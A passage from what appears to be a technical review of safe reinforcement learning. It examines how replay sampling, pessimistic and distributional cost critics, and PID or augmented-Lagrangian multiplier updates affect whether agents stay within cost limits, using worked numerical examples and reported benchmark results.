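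Other recent methods vary the mix of data in each batch. *Real-DRL* (2025) draws from two buffers in proportions that depend on how safe the physical system currently is, and uses only borderline cases when the system is close to being unsafe. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses a teacher policy that steps in when driving becomes dangerous, and the share of the teacher's transitions in each batch depends on how often it intervenes. Late in training, batches therefore consist mostly of ordinary driving, whereas Ju and colleagues' method would still be replaying old failures.

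*Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions* (2025) favours successes instead. It copies the best half of episodes, ranked by success and reward, into a priority buffer, and samples less from that buffer as the success rate rises from 40% to 80%. This may speed up task learning, but it gives a cost critic fewer failures to learn from early in training.

### How selection changes a cost estimate

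Drawing some states and actions more often mainly changes where a neural network with limited capacity is most accurate. It does not by itself change the correct cost of any of them. Selecting by *outcome*, however, can bias the learned cost when outcomes are random. Suppose that driving close to a hazard costs 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, so the expected immediate cost is 0.1. If the learner draws the costly cases ten times as often and does not correct for it, the average becomes 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53.

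Szlak and Shamir used this bias deliberately. They proved that Q-learning with a finite table of values still converges if the replay probabilities converge, but to the values of an altered problem in which the outcomes replayed more often are more common. Their scheme replays the worst outcomes of the most unpredictable actions. In one small grid world, some moves earned 100 with a probability of 0.6 and lost 100 otherwise, for an average of +20. If half the updates for such a move replayed the loss and the rest used ordinary samples, its apparent average would be −40. Ordinary Q-learning took the risky route to the goal, while the biased version avoided that route. In a second grid, the biased version also stayed further from a cliff edge.

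The same effect can be very large for a critic that predicts failures. Suppose 2.5% of stored states lead to a fall, but these states make up 80% of a training batch. The odds of a fall in the training data are then 156 times the real odds, and a state with a 1% chance of a fall appears to have a chance of about 61%. Ju and colleagues reduce the weight of some unsafe samples, but only slightly. On flat ground with random pushes, their critic missed 8% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, compared with 17% and 2% for an earlier fall predictor. Oversampling failures would produce this pattern, but their critic also differed in its labels and in its deliberately cautious averaging of several networks.

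For a learner with a numerical cost limit, such a bias makes it hard to know which limit the policy actually meets. The multiplier can be wrong even if the critic is perfect, because oversampling states near hazards raises the average estimate, just as a buffer full of older, riskier behaviour does. In the earlier example of hazards and open floor, where the correct average was 1.5, a batch with 80% of its states near hazards would give 5.0. The learner can avoid this by training the critics on the selected batch and updating λ with a separate, unselected batch.

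## Does a pessimistic cost estimate restore safety, and what reward does it give up?

A learner can also leave the stored data unchanged and add a safety margin to the cost estimate. In published tests, this usually lowers the average cost, often below the limit. The loss of reward ranges from zero on some speed-limited tasks to nearly two-thirds on PointGoal1. The margin is least reliable where costs are rare, because critics trained on few examples of costs can all give similar estimates that are too low.

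### Uncertain estimates and uncertain outcomes

Suppose a cost critic estimates 4 for an action and the limit is 5. A designer might still want a margin because there is little data about this action and the true average cost could be 6. This uncertainty is called *epistemic*, and more data would reduce it.

The average of 4 could also be correct while individual episodes vary widely. If half the episodes cost 0 and half cost 8, half will exceed 5 however much data the critic has. This variation is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and only a change in the policy or the environment would reduce it.

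A margin for epistemic uncertainty helps the agent meet the ordinary limit on average cost, and it can shrink as data accumulate. A margin for aleatoric uncertainty sets a stricter limit, so the agent gives up some reward even with a perfect critic.

### A margin from disagreement

CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates epistemic uncertainty by training several cost critics and measuring how much they disagree. It uses four critics on the speed-limited tasks and six on the navigation tasks. The critics have the same structure and learn from the same data, and they differ only in their initial random weights. For *N* critics, the estimate is their mean plus *k* standard deviations:

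$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\bar Q_c(s,a)+k\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat Q_c^i(s,a)-\bar Q_c(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

Here $\bar Q_c$ is the mean of the critics' estimates. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a value that the true cost should rarely exceed. If four critics give 3, 4, 5 and 4, their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/4}$, or about 0.71. The bound is 4.35 at *k* = 0.5 and 5.41 at *k* = 2. With a limit of 5, the multiplier λ falls at *k* = 0.5 and rises at *k* = 2.

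The bound also replaces the cost estimate in the policy update, which makes the policy avoid actions whose cost estimates vary widely across critics. For example, if two actions both have a mean estimate of 4, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.5, their bounds at *k* = 0.5 are 4.1 and 4.75. The policy then prefers the second action only if its reward is at least 0.65λ higher.

CAL leaves the margin out of the critics' targets. Each critic bootstraps from its own target network, so the margin doesn't accumulate from step to step. But the downward bias from choosing low estimates does enter the targets and accumulate, so the margin, which is added once at the end, has to be large enough to cover the total bias.

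### Which policies the margin rules out

Suppose the cost limit is 5 and an agent can choose among three policies. The cautious one has a true cost of 3 and earns a reward of 7, the middle one costs 4.6 and earns 9, and the bold one costs 5.5 and earns 10. With exact estimates, the agent would choose the middle policy. Adding a margin of 0.5 raises the estimated costs to 3.5, 5.1 and 6.0, so only the cautious policy stays within the limit and the agent loses 2 units of reward. If the margin later falls to 0.3, the middle policy's estimate drops to 4.9 and the agent can choose it again.

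If the bound is never below the true cost, every policy whose bound is within the limit also has a true cost within it, but some acceptable policies are rejected. The guarantee depends on the margin being large enough. If the critics' mean is 1.0 too low for every policy, a margin of 0.5 puts the bold policy's estimate exactly at the limit of 5, so the agent may choose it even though its true cost is 5.5.

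Wu and colleagues expected the policy to recover the lost reward during training. As the policy settles, new data concentrate around it, the critics' estimates differ less there, and the margin shrinks. On the speed-limited hopper and PointButton2, the difference between estimates fell towards zero and the bound approached the measured cost. This argument relies partly on the policy settling, and CAL adds a penalty that steadies both the policy and the multiplier. Without this penalty, costs swung more and exceeded the limit more often, even when *k* was much larger.

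A larger *k* generally lowered cost in both training and testing, but too large a value limited reward. With *k* at 0, the learner still averaged several critics and kept the steadying penalty, but it violated the cost limit far more often and never learned a policy that met the limit on PointButton2 or CarButton1. Wu and colleagues set *k* to 0.5 for every task except PointPush1, where they used 0.8.

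The number of critics mattered less. More critics generally lowered the cost, more clearly on CarButton2, a harder task, than on the hopper or PointButton2. Part of this benefit may come from a larger margin. The formula divides by *N*, which makes the average squared disagreement too small by a factor of (*N* − 1)/*N*. If the critics' errors are independent, going from 4 critics to 20 enlarges the typical margin by about 13% at the same *k*.

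In the driving tests by Li and colleagues, CAL had 23 collisions in 2,000 drives at the intersection, compared with 33 for SAC-Lag, and 36 compared with 55 at a T-junction. When overtaking on a highway, CAL had 186 collisions, barely fewer than SAC-Lag's 194. At the T-junction, CAL also failed to reach its goal in time in 17 drives, which never happened with SAC-Lag. CAL's caution seems to have caused these timeouts, but a single training run is weak evidence, and the steadying penalty may account for some of the difference.

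### A margin for bad episodes

Worst-case SAC (Yang and colleagues, 2021) accounts for variation between outcomes by replacing the average cost with the CVaR, the average over the worst fraction *q* of outcomes, in both the policy update and the multiplier update. One critic estimates the mean cost of an action and another estimates the variance. The learner combines them with the Gaussian formula that off-policy TRC also uses, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. For the worst 10%, the factor is about 1.755, so a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 give a CVaR of 4 + 1.755 × 2, or about 7.5. If the limit is 5, the multiplier rises even though the mean cost is below the limit.

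If the standard deviation stayed at 2, the policy would have to bring its mean cost below about 1.5. More data would not relax this requirement. In return, keeping the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the limit ensures that at most a tenth of all episodes exceed it. A limit of 5 on the mean would permit an average cost of 50 in the worst tenth if the other episodes had zero cost.

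The Gaussian formula is inaccurate for rare, severe costs. Suppose an action costs 100 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 9.9. The worst tenth of outcomes averages 10, but the formula gives 18.5, which is too cautious. The worst hundredth averages 100, but the formula gives 27.5, which is far too optimistic.

*GIN* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies worst-case SAC to simulated city driving and describes two related problems. A very cautious risk level makes the agent too pessimistic, and when cost signals are sparse, the estimated variance shrinks and the CVaR falls back towards the mean. In response, the system makes costs more frequent by predicting the paths of nearby vehicles and adding a cost when a predicted path looks dangerous, so the critic doesn't have to learn from collisions alone.

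Wu and colleagues also found the learned variance less stable than the disagreement among several critics, and suggested this was one reason worst-case SAC did worse than CAL in their tests. But the two measure different things. If the critics had all learned a risky action's average cost perfectly, they would agree on it, and CAL would add no margin however much the outcomes varied.

### Learning the shape of the cost distribution

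A critic can learn the distribution of costs without assuming it is Gaussian. *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) does this with an *implicit quantile network*. The network takes a state, an action and a level between 0 and 1, and predicts the cost quantile at that level. At level 0.9, for example, it should predict a cost that 90% of outcomes do not exceed.

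At level 0.9, the training loss weights a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction rises until only a tenth of the targets lie above it. To estimate the CVaR for the worst 10%, the learner draws random levels between 0.9 and 1 and averages the network's predictions at those levels.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* combines such a cost critic with several pairs of reward critics. It also bounds the error in the CVaR by $\delta/\sqrt{q}$, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles over all levels and q is the fraction of worst outcomes that the CVaR averages. The bound is therefore looser at more cautious risk levels. With δ at 0.5, the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.7 for the worst half of outcomes and by up to 1.6 for the worst tenth.

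SL-SAC sets its multiplier λ from the measured costs of recent training episodes, not from the critic's cost estimate. OmniSafe's SAC-Lag also uses measured costs, but SL-SAC compares their CVaR with the limit instead of their mean. A critic that underestimates cost everywhere therefore cannot lower λ. Worst-case SAC lacks this protection because its multiplier depends on the critic's estimate of the risk.

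The experiments covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. SL-SAC had the lowest average cost on seven tasks, including one tie. The worst-case SAC in this comparison used the quantile version of the cost critic. The table gives average reward and cost for six of the tasks.

| Task | SAC-Lag: reward | SAC-Lag: cost | Worst-case SAC: reward | Worst-case SAC: cost | SL-SAC: reward | SL-SAC: cost |
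|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 1,707 | 13.7 | 2,846 | 10.6 | 3,104 | 3.6 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 2,582 | 28.2 | 2,705 | 29.1 | 3,004 | 5.1 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5,142 | 0.3 | 2,995 | 7.2 | 5,184 | 0.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.9 | 17.3 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 22.2 | 10.1 |
| PointGoal1 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 16.9 |
| PointCircle1 | 71.6 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 10.7 | 46.7 | 19.2 |

SAC-Lag kept its average cost under the limit on six of the ten tasks, worst-case SAC on nine and SL-SAC on all ten. So pessimism helped the agents meet the limit, but its effect on reward depended on the task. Worst-case SAC earned less reward than SAC-Lag on all four navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, it earned 64% less and left most of the permitted cost unused. On the ant and the walker, SL-SAC had the highest reward and the lowest cost of the three methods.

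Two features of the comparison make it hard to credit the cost critic alone for SL-SAC's results. SL-SAC has extra reward critics, trained with random noise in their weight updates, and replacing that training method lowered its reward. SL-SAC also applies the cost limit of 25 to the worst part of its episodes, so its average cost should be lower by design. The main comparison gives every method the same limit, so it does not show how SAC-Lag would do with a lower limit, such as 15 or 20.

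A more direct test varied only the risk level, *q*. As *q* fell from 1, where the CVaR equals the mean, to 0.2, the cost during training fell and reward stayed at a similar level. At *q* = 1, the cost was often near or above the limit.

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with randomly generated roads and traffic, no method reached the limit of 0.1 collisions or off-road events per drive. SL-SAC and worst-case SAC came closest. The paper attributes the failure to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. If so, no cost estimate, however pessimistic, could have produced a policy that met the limit.

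### Correcting the bias in both directions

A fixed margin gives up reward unnecessarily whenever the critics' cost estimates are already accurate or too high. Zhang and colleagues found that the direction of the bias changed with λ, so they designed a correction that can raise or lower the estimates. They train *N* cost critics and choose a whole number *K* between −(*N* − 1) and *N* − 1. If *K* is positive, the target leaves out the *K* lowest estimates at the next state and averages the rest; if *K* is negative, it leaves out the |*K*| highest instead.

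With estimates of 3, 4, 4 and 5, the plain average is 4. The adjusted estimate is 4.33 when *K* is 1, 5 when *K* is 3, and 3.67 when *K* is −1. Unlike CAL's margin, this adjustment goes into the critics' targets, so it can offset the bias at each step before the bias builds up.

Their theorem makes the same assumptions as Thrun and Schwartz, with *M* equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, but covers *N* critics. Under these conditions, the expected bias rises with *K*. The extreme setting, in which the target uses only the highest of the *N* estimates, shows how much bias it can overcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest of *N* errors lies below *x* with probability $x^N$. If the policy then picks the action with the lowest such value, the average is

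$$t=\int_0^1(1-x^N)^M\,dx=\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{j}{j+1/N}.$$

On the original scale, the expected bias is γε(2*t* − 1). The paper prints 1 + 2*t*, apparently by mistake, since no bias in the target can exceed γε. With five actions and one critic, the bias is −0.67γε. Taking the higher of two critics changes it to −0.26γε, the highest of ten to +0.60γε, and the lowest of ten to −0.60γε or lower. With enough critics, some intermediate value of *K* should therefore bring the bias close to zero.

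To find that value, the learner runs a test episode with the current policy. For each state and action in the episode, it compares the critics' average estimate with the discounted cost that followed. A feedback controller then sets *K* using the average difference δ, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. As printed, the rule adds multiples of δ, so positive multiples would raise estimates that were already too high. The rule corrects the bias only if the multiples are negative or the code reverses the sign.

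The SAC version of the method kept the average cost within the limit on all nine tasks, often narrowly. On the half-cheetah task, the cost was 150.8 against a limit of 152.0, and on a task where an ant runs in circles, it was 48.3 against 50. An agent with a large fixed margin would usually stay further below the limit. On PointGoal1, with a limit of 3, the method earned a reward of 22.2 at a cost of 2.9, while the best of five on-policy methods earned 5.8. The TQC version went slightly over the limit on four tasks.

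When Zhang and colleagues replaced the adjustable average with a plain one over the same number of critics, the learning curves fluctuated more on the walker and the swimmer. Results on the walker hardly changed with 10, 15 or 20 critics. These tests support the adjustment on speed-limited tasks, but they did not include the two navigation tasks. The strong PointGoal1 result could therefore be due more to other parts of the method, such as the buffer of initial states.

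### Cutting off the lowest costs

COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, uses *truncated quantile critics*. Five cost critics each predict a set of quantiles. To compute a target, the learner pools the quantiles from all five and drops some of the lowest. For reward, it drops some of the highest instead. Changing the number dropped adjusts the target's pessimism in finer steps than adding or removing whole critics.

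Dropping the lowest cost quantiles makes the estimate more pessimistic. If the pooled quantiles are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7, dropping the two lowest raises their average from 2.5 to 3.33. On the speed-limited tasks, COX-Q's test cost quickly fell to nearly zero, well below the limit, while reward stayed high. Versions of COX-Q with a different exploration rule, or with none, also earned more reward than the competing methods, so Li and colleagues attributed most of the gain in reward to the critics.

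On the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues had to turn truncation off. Rewards for reaching a goal and costs for entering a hazard are both rare in these tasks, and dropping too many quantiles slowed learning. Truncation drops the highest reward quantiles, which may be the only ones that reflect reaching the goal. Most cost quantiles may be zero, and if truncation drops a fifth of the cost quantiles, all of them zeros, the average rises by 25%. That higher average enters the next target, where truncation can raise it again. In the driving tests, they kept a little truncation for reward but none for cost.

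For navigation, COX-Q kept the pooled quantiles and used an upper bound on the CVaR in the policy and multiplier updates, as worst-case SAC does. The bound covered the upper half of the cost distribution. The evaluation compared the critics' estimates with the costs of recorded test episodes, over five tasks with ten training runs each. COX-Q's bias approached zero during training, whereas the other off-policy methods, including CAL and a version of worst-case SAC, were too conservative or unstable.

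Early in training, however, COX-Q also underestimated the cost, and both training and test costs went over the limit. Changing the exploration rule made little difference on these tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are sparse. The pessimistic bound was in place from the start but did not protect the agent early on, when it had seen the fewest hazards.

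CAL also ran with one update per environment step instead of its usual 20. With costs of 0 or 1, more updates quickly made it too conservative and lowered its reward. The same kind of margin can therefore be too small early on and too large later, depending on how the learner uses its data.

### Remembering where costs occurred

Gao and colleagues raise the cost estimate only near states that have already proved dangerous. Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. It compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, finds the ten stored states nearest to the current one, and computes an additional *intrinsic cost*:

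$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001 .$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the distance to the *i*-th stored state. If the current state matches all ten, the intrinsic cost is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The learner rescales this value, multiplies it by a weight *w*, and adds it to the real cost in the critic's target. This raises the estimated cost when the robot is near a stored hazard and changes it little on open floor.

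The weight depends on the measured bias. Let *b* be the critic's estimate minus the discounted cost in recent episodes, and let η be a step size. The new weight after the *n*-th update is

$$w'=\max\Big\{0,\ \gamma^{n}\Big(w-\frac{\eta\,b}{c^I}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Suppose *w* is 1, η is 0.1 and $c^I$ is 0.5, and ignore the factor $\gamma^n$ for now. If the critic is 0.5 too low, the weight *w* rises to 1.1, and if the critic is 0.5 too high, *w* falls to 0.9. The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the extra cost fade, which the convergence proof requires. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^n$ drops below 1% after about 460 updates, so the rule as written would almost stop correcting the critic by then, even if some bias remained.

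Gao and colleagues added MICE to two on-policy methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, and trained agents for 10 million steps on eight tasks. MICE broke the cost limit much less often than the comparison methods, and its reward was usually similar or higher. On the four speed-limited tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. MICE estimated higher costs than the standard methods did, and the measured bias of its estimates approached zero.

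To test whether any increase in the estimates would work as well, they also replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it doesn't help the policy tell them apart. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that where a learner adds pessimism can matter as much as how much it adds.

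Li and colleagues think the idea could apply to off-policy learning, but Gao and colleagues did not test it there. A memory filled from a large replay buffer would also contain hazards that the current policy no longer approaches.

### When all the critics are wrong together

CAL's margin measures how much the critics differ from one another, which is not the same as how far they are from the truth. Write critic *i*'s estimate as

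$$\hat Q_c^i=Q_c+b+e_i ,$$

where *b* is an error that all the critics share and $e_i$ is specific to one critic. The shared error cancels out of the standard deviation, so the margin is the same whether *b* is 0 or −5. In the earlier case of a policy with a true cost of 6 and an estimate of 4.2, a margin at *k* = 0.5 would cover the gap only if the critics' standard deviation were at least 3.6. If they gave 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.2, the margin would be less than 0.04.

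The critics are likely to share errors because they learn from the same transitions and the policy moves towards actions to which they all assign a low cost. If the buffer contains no visits to a hazard, every critic may learn from the zero costs recorded nearby that the area is safe. The margin then nearly vanishes where it is most needed.

Wu and colleagues use the spread among the critics to approximate the uncertainty left by too little data, a simple technique that they say is widely used and works well. Their results support it on average, since removing the margin led to many more violations. But the bound was too low early in training on PointButton2, where costs are sparse. Wu and colleagues expected more critics to make the uncertainty estimate more reliable. Adding critics does give a more precise measure of their disagreement, but it cannot reveal an error they all share.

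Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that the critics may become too similar in situations the buffer hardly covers, because they all learn from the same pooled quantiles. They suggest using techniques that keep the critics' predictions different, such as adding fixed random functions to the critics, and replaying rare costs more often. They did not test these remedies.

SL-SAC adds random noise to the weight updates of its reward critics to keep them different from one another. Applying the same technique to the cost critic made training unstable and the CVaR estimates inaccurate, and the agent exceeded the cost limit. The final method therefore has a single cost critic and no measure of epistemic uncertainty about cost. It relies on measured episode costs to correct the multiplier.

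The adaptive ensemble has a similar weakness. Its theorem assumes independent errors, and if all the critics give the same wrong value, dropping some changes nothing. Its feedback rule would at least detect the problem, because it compares the estimates with measured costs. But this comparison requires new episodes from the current policy, and when costs are rare, a single test episode may contain no costs. The critics would then appear to overestimate the cost, and the rule would lower their estimates.

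Averaging the bias over many episodes can still miss a dangerous error. Suppose the critics' cost estimates are 1 too high on open floor and 3 too low near hazards, and the policy spends three-quarters of its time on open floor and the rest near hazards. The average bias is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the adaptive ensemble would make no correction. MICE would add cost near hazards stored in its memory, but it cannot do so for a hazard the agent has not yet entered.

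## How can the multiplier be kept from swinging?

A safety margin changes the point at which the multiplier λ starts to rise, but λ can still go through long swings that move the policy's cost back and forth across the limit. This can happen even with exact cost estimates, because λ adds up past violations and so responds late. Researchers have tried making λ respond faster, solving for it afresh on each batch, and adding a second multiplier that never falls. These changes often steady the cost, but they all still rely on the learned cost critic.

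### One turn of the cycle

In a hypothetical example, the effects of reward and cost on the policy cancel out when λ is 1. In each round of training, the policy's cost per episode falls by 10 for every unit of λ above 1 and rises by 10 for every unit below. Before each policy update, the learner raises λ by 0.1 for every unit of cost above the limit of 25, or lowers it by 0.1 for every unit below.

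| Round | λ | Cost per episode (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 35 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 35 |
| 6 | 1 | 35 |

The cost starts 10 over the limit, so λ rises to 2 and the cost falls to 25. The policy now meets the limit, but λ is still 2, so the cost drops further, to 15. λ starts to fall only then, and it passes 1 while the cost is still well below the limit, so it keeps falling to 0. Reward now dominates, the cost rises back to 35, and round 6 ends where the cycle began. The average cost over the six rounds is 25, so averaging over training would hide the swings.

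The swings may die down in real training, for example because cost often gets harder to reduce as it falls. But better cost estimates alone would not remove what causes them. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the best multiplier for a fixed policy jumps at the cost limit even when the cost is known exactly. Updating the multiplier in the usual small steps turns this jump into a slow drift, which causes the delay.

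### What a slow or noisy critic adds

Suppose the cost starts at only 27. If the learner updates λ from the current round's cost, the cost goes through 27, 25, 23, 23, 25 and 27, then repeats. If the learner instead uses the previous round's cost, the sequence becomes 27, 25, 21, 17, 17, 25, 35, 45, 45. One round of delay lengthens the cycle from six rounds to eight and raises the peak from 2 over the limit to 20 over.

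An off-policy cost critic has several such delays. Its target network follows it slowly, the estimated cost of a hazard spreads back to earlier states one step at a time, and the batch contains states from older policies. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier's lag as inherent in its ordinary update, because the policy's safety can change faster than the multiplier does.

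Noise also disturbs λ, because its errors accumulate over updates. Independent errors partly cancel, but their sum still grows with the square root of the number of updates. A critic's errors can persist for many updates, so they cancel less. Averaging over more data reduces the noise but adds delay, which lengthens the cycle. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) attributes oscillating multipliers in off-policy learning to distribution shift, which increases the bias and variance of the cost estimates.

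Changing the step size trades one problem for another. In the example, quartering the step size would roughly double the length of the cycle. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, while one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overly cautious.

### PID control

Engineers have long dealt with similar swings in heating systems and motors, often with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied it to λ. With $J_c$ for the latest measured cost, their rule is

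$$I\leftarrow\max(0,\;I+J_c-d),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\;K_P(J_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\max\big(0,\,J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}}\big)\Big).$$

The integral term, $K_I I$, is the ordinary multiplier, a running sum of past violations. The proportional term depends only on the current violation, so it raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops below. In the six-round example, where $K_I$ is 0.1, adding a proportional term with $K_P$ at 0.05 changes the costs to 35, 20, 17.5, 23.8, 28.1, 27.2 and 24.5. The next peak is then about 3 over the limit instead of 10.

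The proportional term alone could not hold the cost at the limit. It is zero there, but this policy needs λ = 1 to stay at the limit. With $K_P$ at 0.05 and no integral term, the cost would have to settle 20 above the limit to produce λ = 1.

The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. If the cost goes from 15 to 22 and $K_D$ is 0.1, this term adds 0.7 to λ, although the other two terms are pushing λ down. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it never weakens the penalty while the policy is becoming safer.

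Stooke and colleagues explain the damping with the equation for a weight on a spring. Let *x* be the policy's weights and *g* the cost minus the limit. In continuous time, with the ordinary multiplier,

$$\ddot x+A\,\dot x+\alpha\,g\,\nabla g=0 .$$

The last term acts as a spring that pulls the policy back to the limit, and α is the multiplier's step size. The matrix *A* acts as friction and depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. A proportional term of strength β adds $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ to *A*. This addition is never negative in any direction, so it can only increase the friction.

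They tested the rule with PPO on Safety Gym tasks. With the ordinary multiplier, λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as this equation predicts. Raising $K_I$ also shrank the swings, but reward fell because λ then jumped between extremes in response to noise. Adding a proportional term let them keep $K_I$ moderate. On four tasks, with four runs per setting, the term reduced the total violation during training for every $K_I$ below 0.1, usually without a large loss of reward.

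The right settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, λ has to be ten times larger to balance them. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, the learning curves were then almost the same whether the rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

These tests were on-policy and used measured episode costs. To cope with noise, the derivative term compared costs 15 rounds apart, which was about 200,000 environment steps. That is a small part of a 40-million-step run but a fifth of the million steps an off-policy learner may get. This could be one reason PID control has helped less in off-policy learning.

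Liu and colleagues compared SAC-Lag with SAC-PID, which updates λ differently, on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and mostly default settings. SAC-PID had a lower average cost on four tasks and a higher one on the other four. It exceeded the limit on three tasks, while SAC-Lag exceeded it on four.

On-policy results are mixed too. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier when each was added to TRPO, the algorithm that CPO extends, even after considerable tuning. On one car navigation task, PID control lowered the mean cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th-percentile episode cost from 64 to 83. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both rules as special cases of a controller that also estimates and cancels outside disturbances. It reports smaller oscillations, but only in simulation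 so far.

### The augmented Lagrangian

CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, damps the swings inside the policy update. Besides its upper bound on cost, it adds a quadratic penalty to the objective, a technique called the *augmented Lagrangian*. Writing $Q_c$ for the batch average of the cost estimate, the policy maximises

$$Q_r-\lambda\,(Q_c-d)-\frac{c}{2}\,(Q_c-d)^2 ,$$

where *c* is a fixed strength, not the cost of a step. Differentiating the two penalty terms with respect to $Q_c$ gives the weight that the policy update actually puts on cost:

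$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-c\,(d-Q_c)\big).$$

With λ = 0.3, *c* = 10 and *d* = 5, a cost estimate of 5.2 gives a weight of 0.3 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.3, which pushes the policy strongly back towards the limit. At 4.98, the weight is 0.3 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.1. At 4.9, the formula gives −0.7, so the weight is set to 0 and the policy is trained on reward alone. The stored multiplier is 0.3 in all three cases. The weight on cost can therefore drop as soon as the policy is safe, even if λ takes thousands of updates to fall.

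The extra term has the same form as proportional control with $K_P$ equal to *c*. But CAL computes it from the critic's estimate on a single batch, whereas Stooke and colleagues used smoothed measurements. When *c* is 10, an error of 0.1 in the estimate changes the weight by 1. If the true cost is 5.2 and the estimate is 4.9, the policy ignores cost completely even though it exceeds the limit.

Wu and colleagues tested different values of *c*, which sets the damping. With *c* at 0, performance swung severely, which hurt both reward and safety. Larger values reduced the swings but made reward grow more slowly, because any policy with an estimated cost over the limit was penalized heavily. They chose 10 for most tasks, 100 for the ant, and 1,000 for the half-cheetah and the humanoid. Differences in the scale of reward and cost may explain some of that range, but a new task probably needs a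 new value.

They also prove that the swings die down under certain conditions. They define an "energy" that grows with how fast the policy and λ change, and show that it decreases steadily if *c* is large enough and the policy is already near a local optimum. The optimum must lie exactly on the limit, with a positive multiplier and suitable curvature around it. The proof does not establish how large *c* must be or how close to the optimum the policy must be.

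A quadratic penalty adds the same friction as a proportional term, but Stooke and colleagues note that it also adds $c\,g\,\nabla^2 g$, which can be negative. This extra term has little effect close to the limit, where *g* is almost zero, but it can counteract the damping far from the limit, which is why the restriction to a neighbourhood is needed.

The proof also assumes continuous time, but a real learner updates in discrete steps and can overshoot. In the six-round example, a proportional strength of 0.2 instead of 0.05 would cut the cost from 35 to 5 in one round.

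Yu and colleagues put the quadratic term on λ instead of on the cost. By itself, this term makes λ proportional to the violation, so λ again stays positive only while the cost is above the limit. They therefore add a second cost average, weighted towards the episodes with the best combination of reward and cost, so that λ can be positive while the policy is still under the limit. In theory, the method converges to the best policy if one of its constants has the right value, but that value depends on the best multiplier, which nobody knows in advance.

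### Solving for the actions first

CVPO has no slowly changing multiplier for cost. For each batch, it first works out the best allowed distribution over actions and then trains the policy network to imitate it. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states the first problem as

$$\max_q\ \mathbb E_{q}[Q_r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{q}[Q_c]\le d,\qquad \mathbb E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\varepsilon_E .$$

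Here *q* gives each sampled action a probability, and the cap on the KL divergence keeps *q* close to the current policy π. The solution has a simple form:

$$q^*(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda^*Q_c(s,a)}{\eta^*}\Big).$$

The learner finds λ* and the "temperature" η*, which controls how sharply *q* favours the best actions, by minimising

$$\lambda d+\eta\,\varepsilon_E+\eta\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\exp\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big)\Big].$$

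This function is convex, so a standard solver can find its minimum. The minimum is unique except in special cases, such as when the reward estimates are exactly proportional to the cost estimates.

Suppose a bold action has reward 10 and cost 4, a careful one has reward 7 and cost 2, and the policy picks each half the time. Its average cost is 3, and the limit is 2.5. At η = 1, the solution is λ = 2.05, which gives the bold action a score of 10 − 2.05 × 4 = 1.8 and the careful one a score of 2.9. The exponentials of these scores are about 6 and 18, so *q* picks the bold action a quarter of the time. Its average cost is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5.

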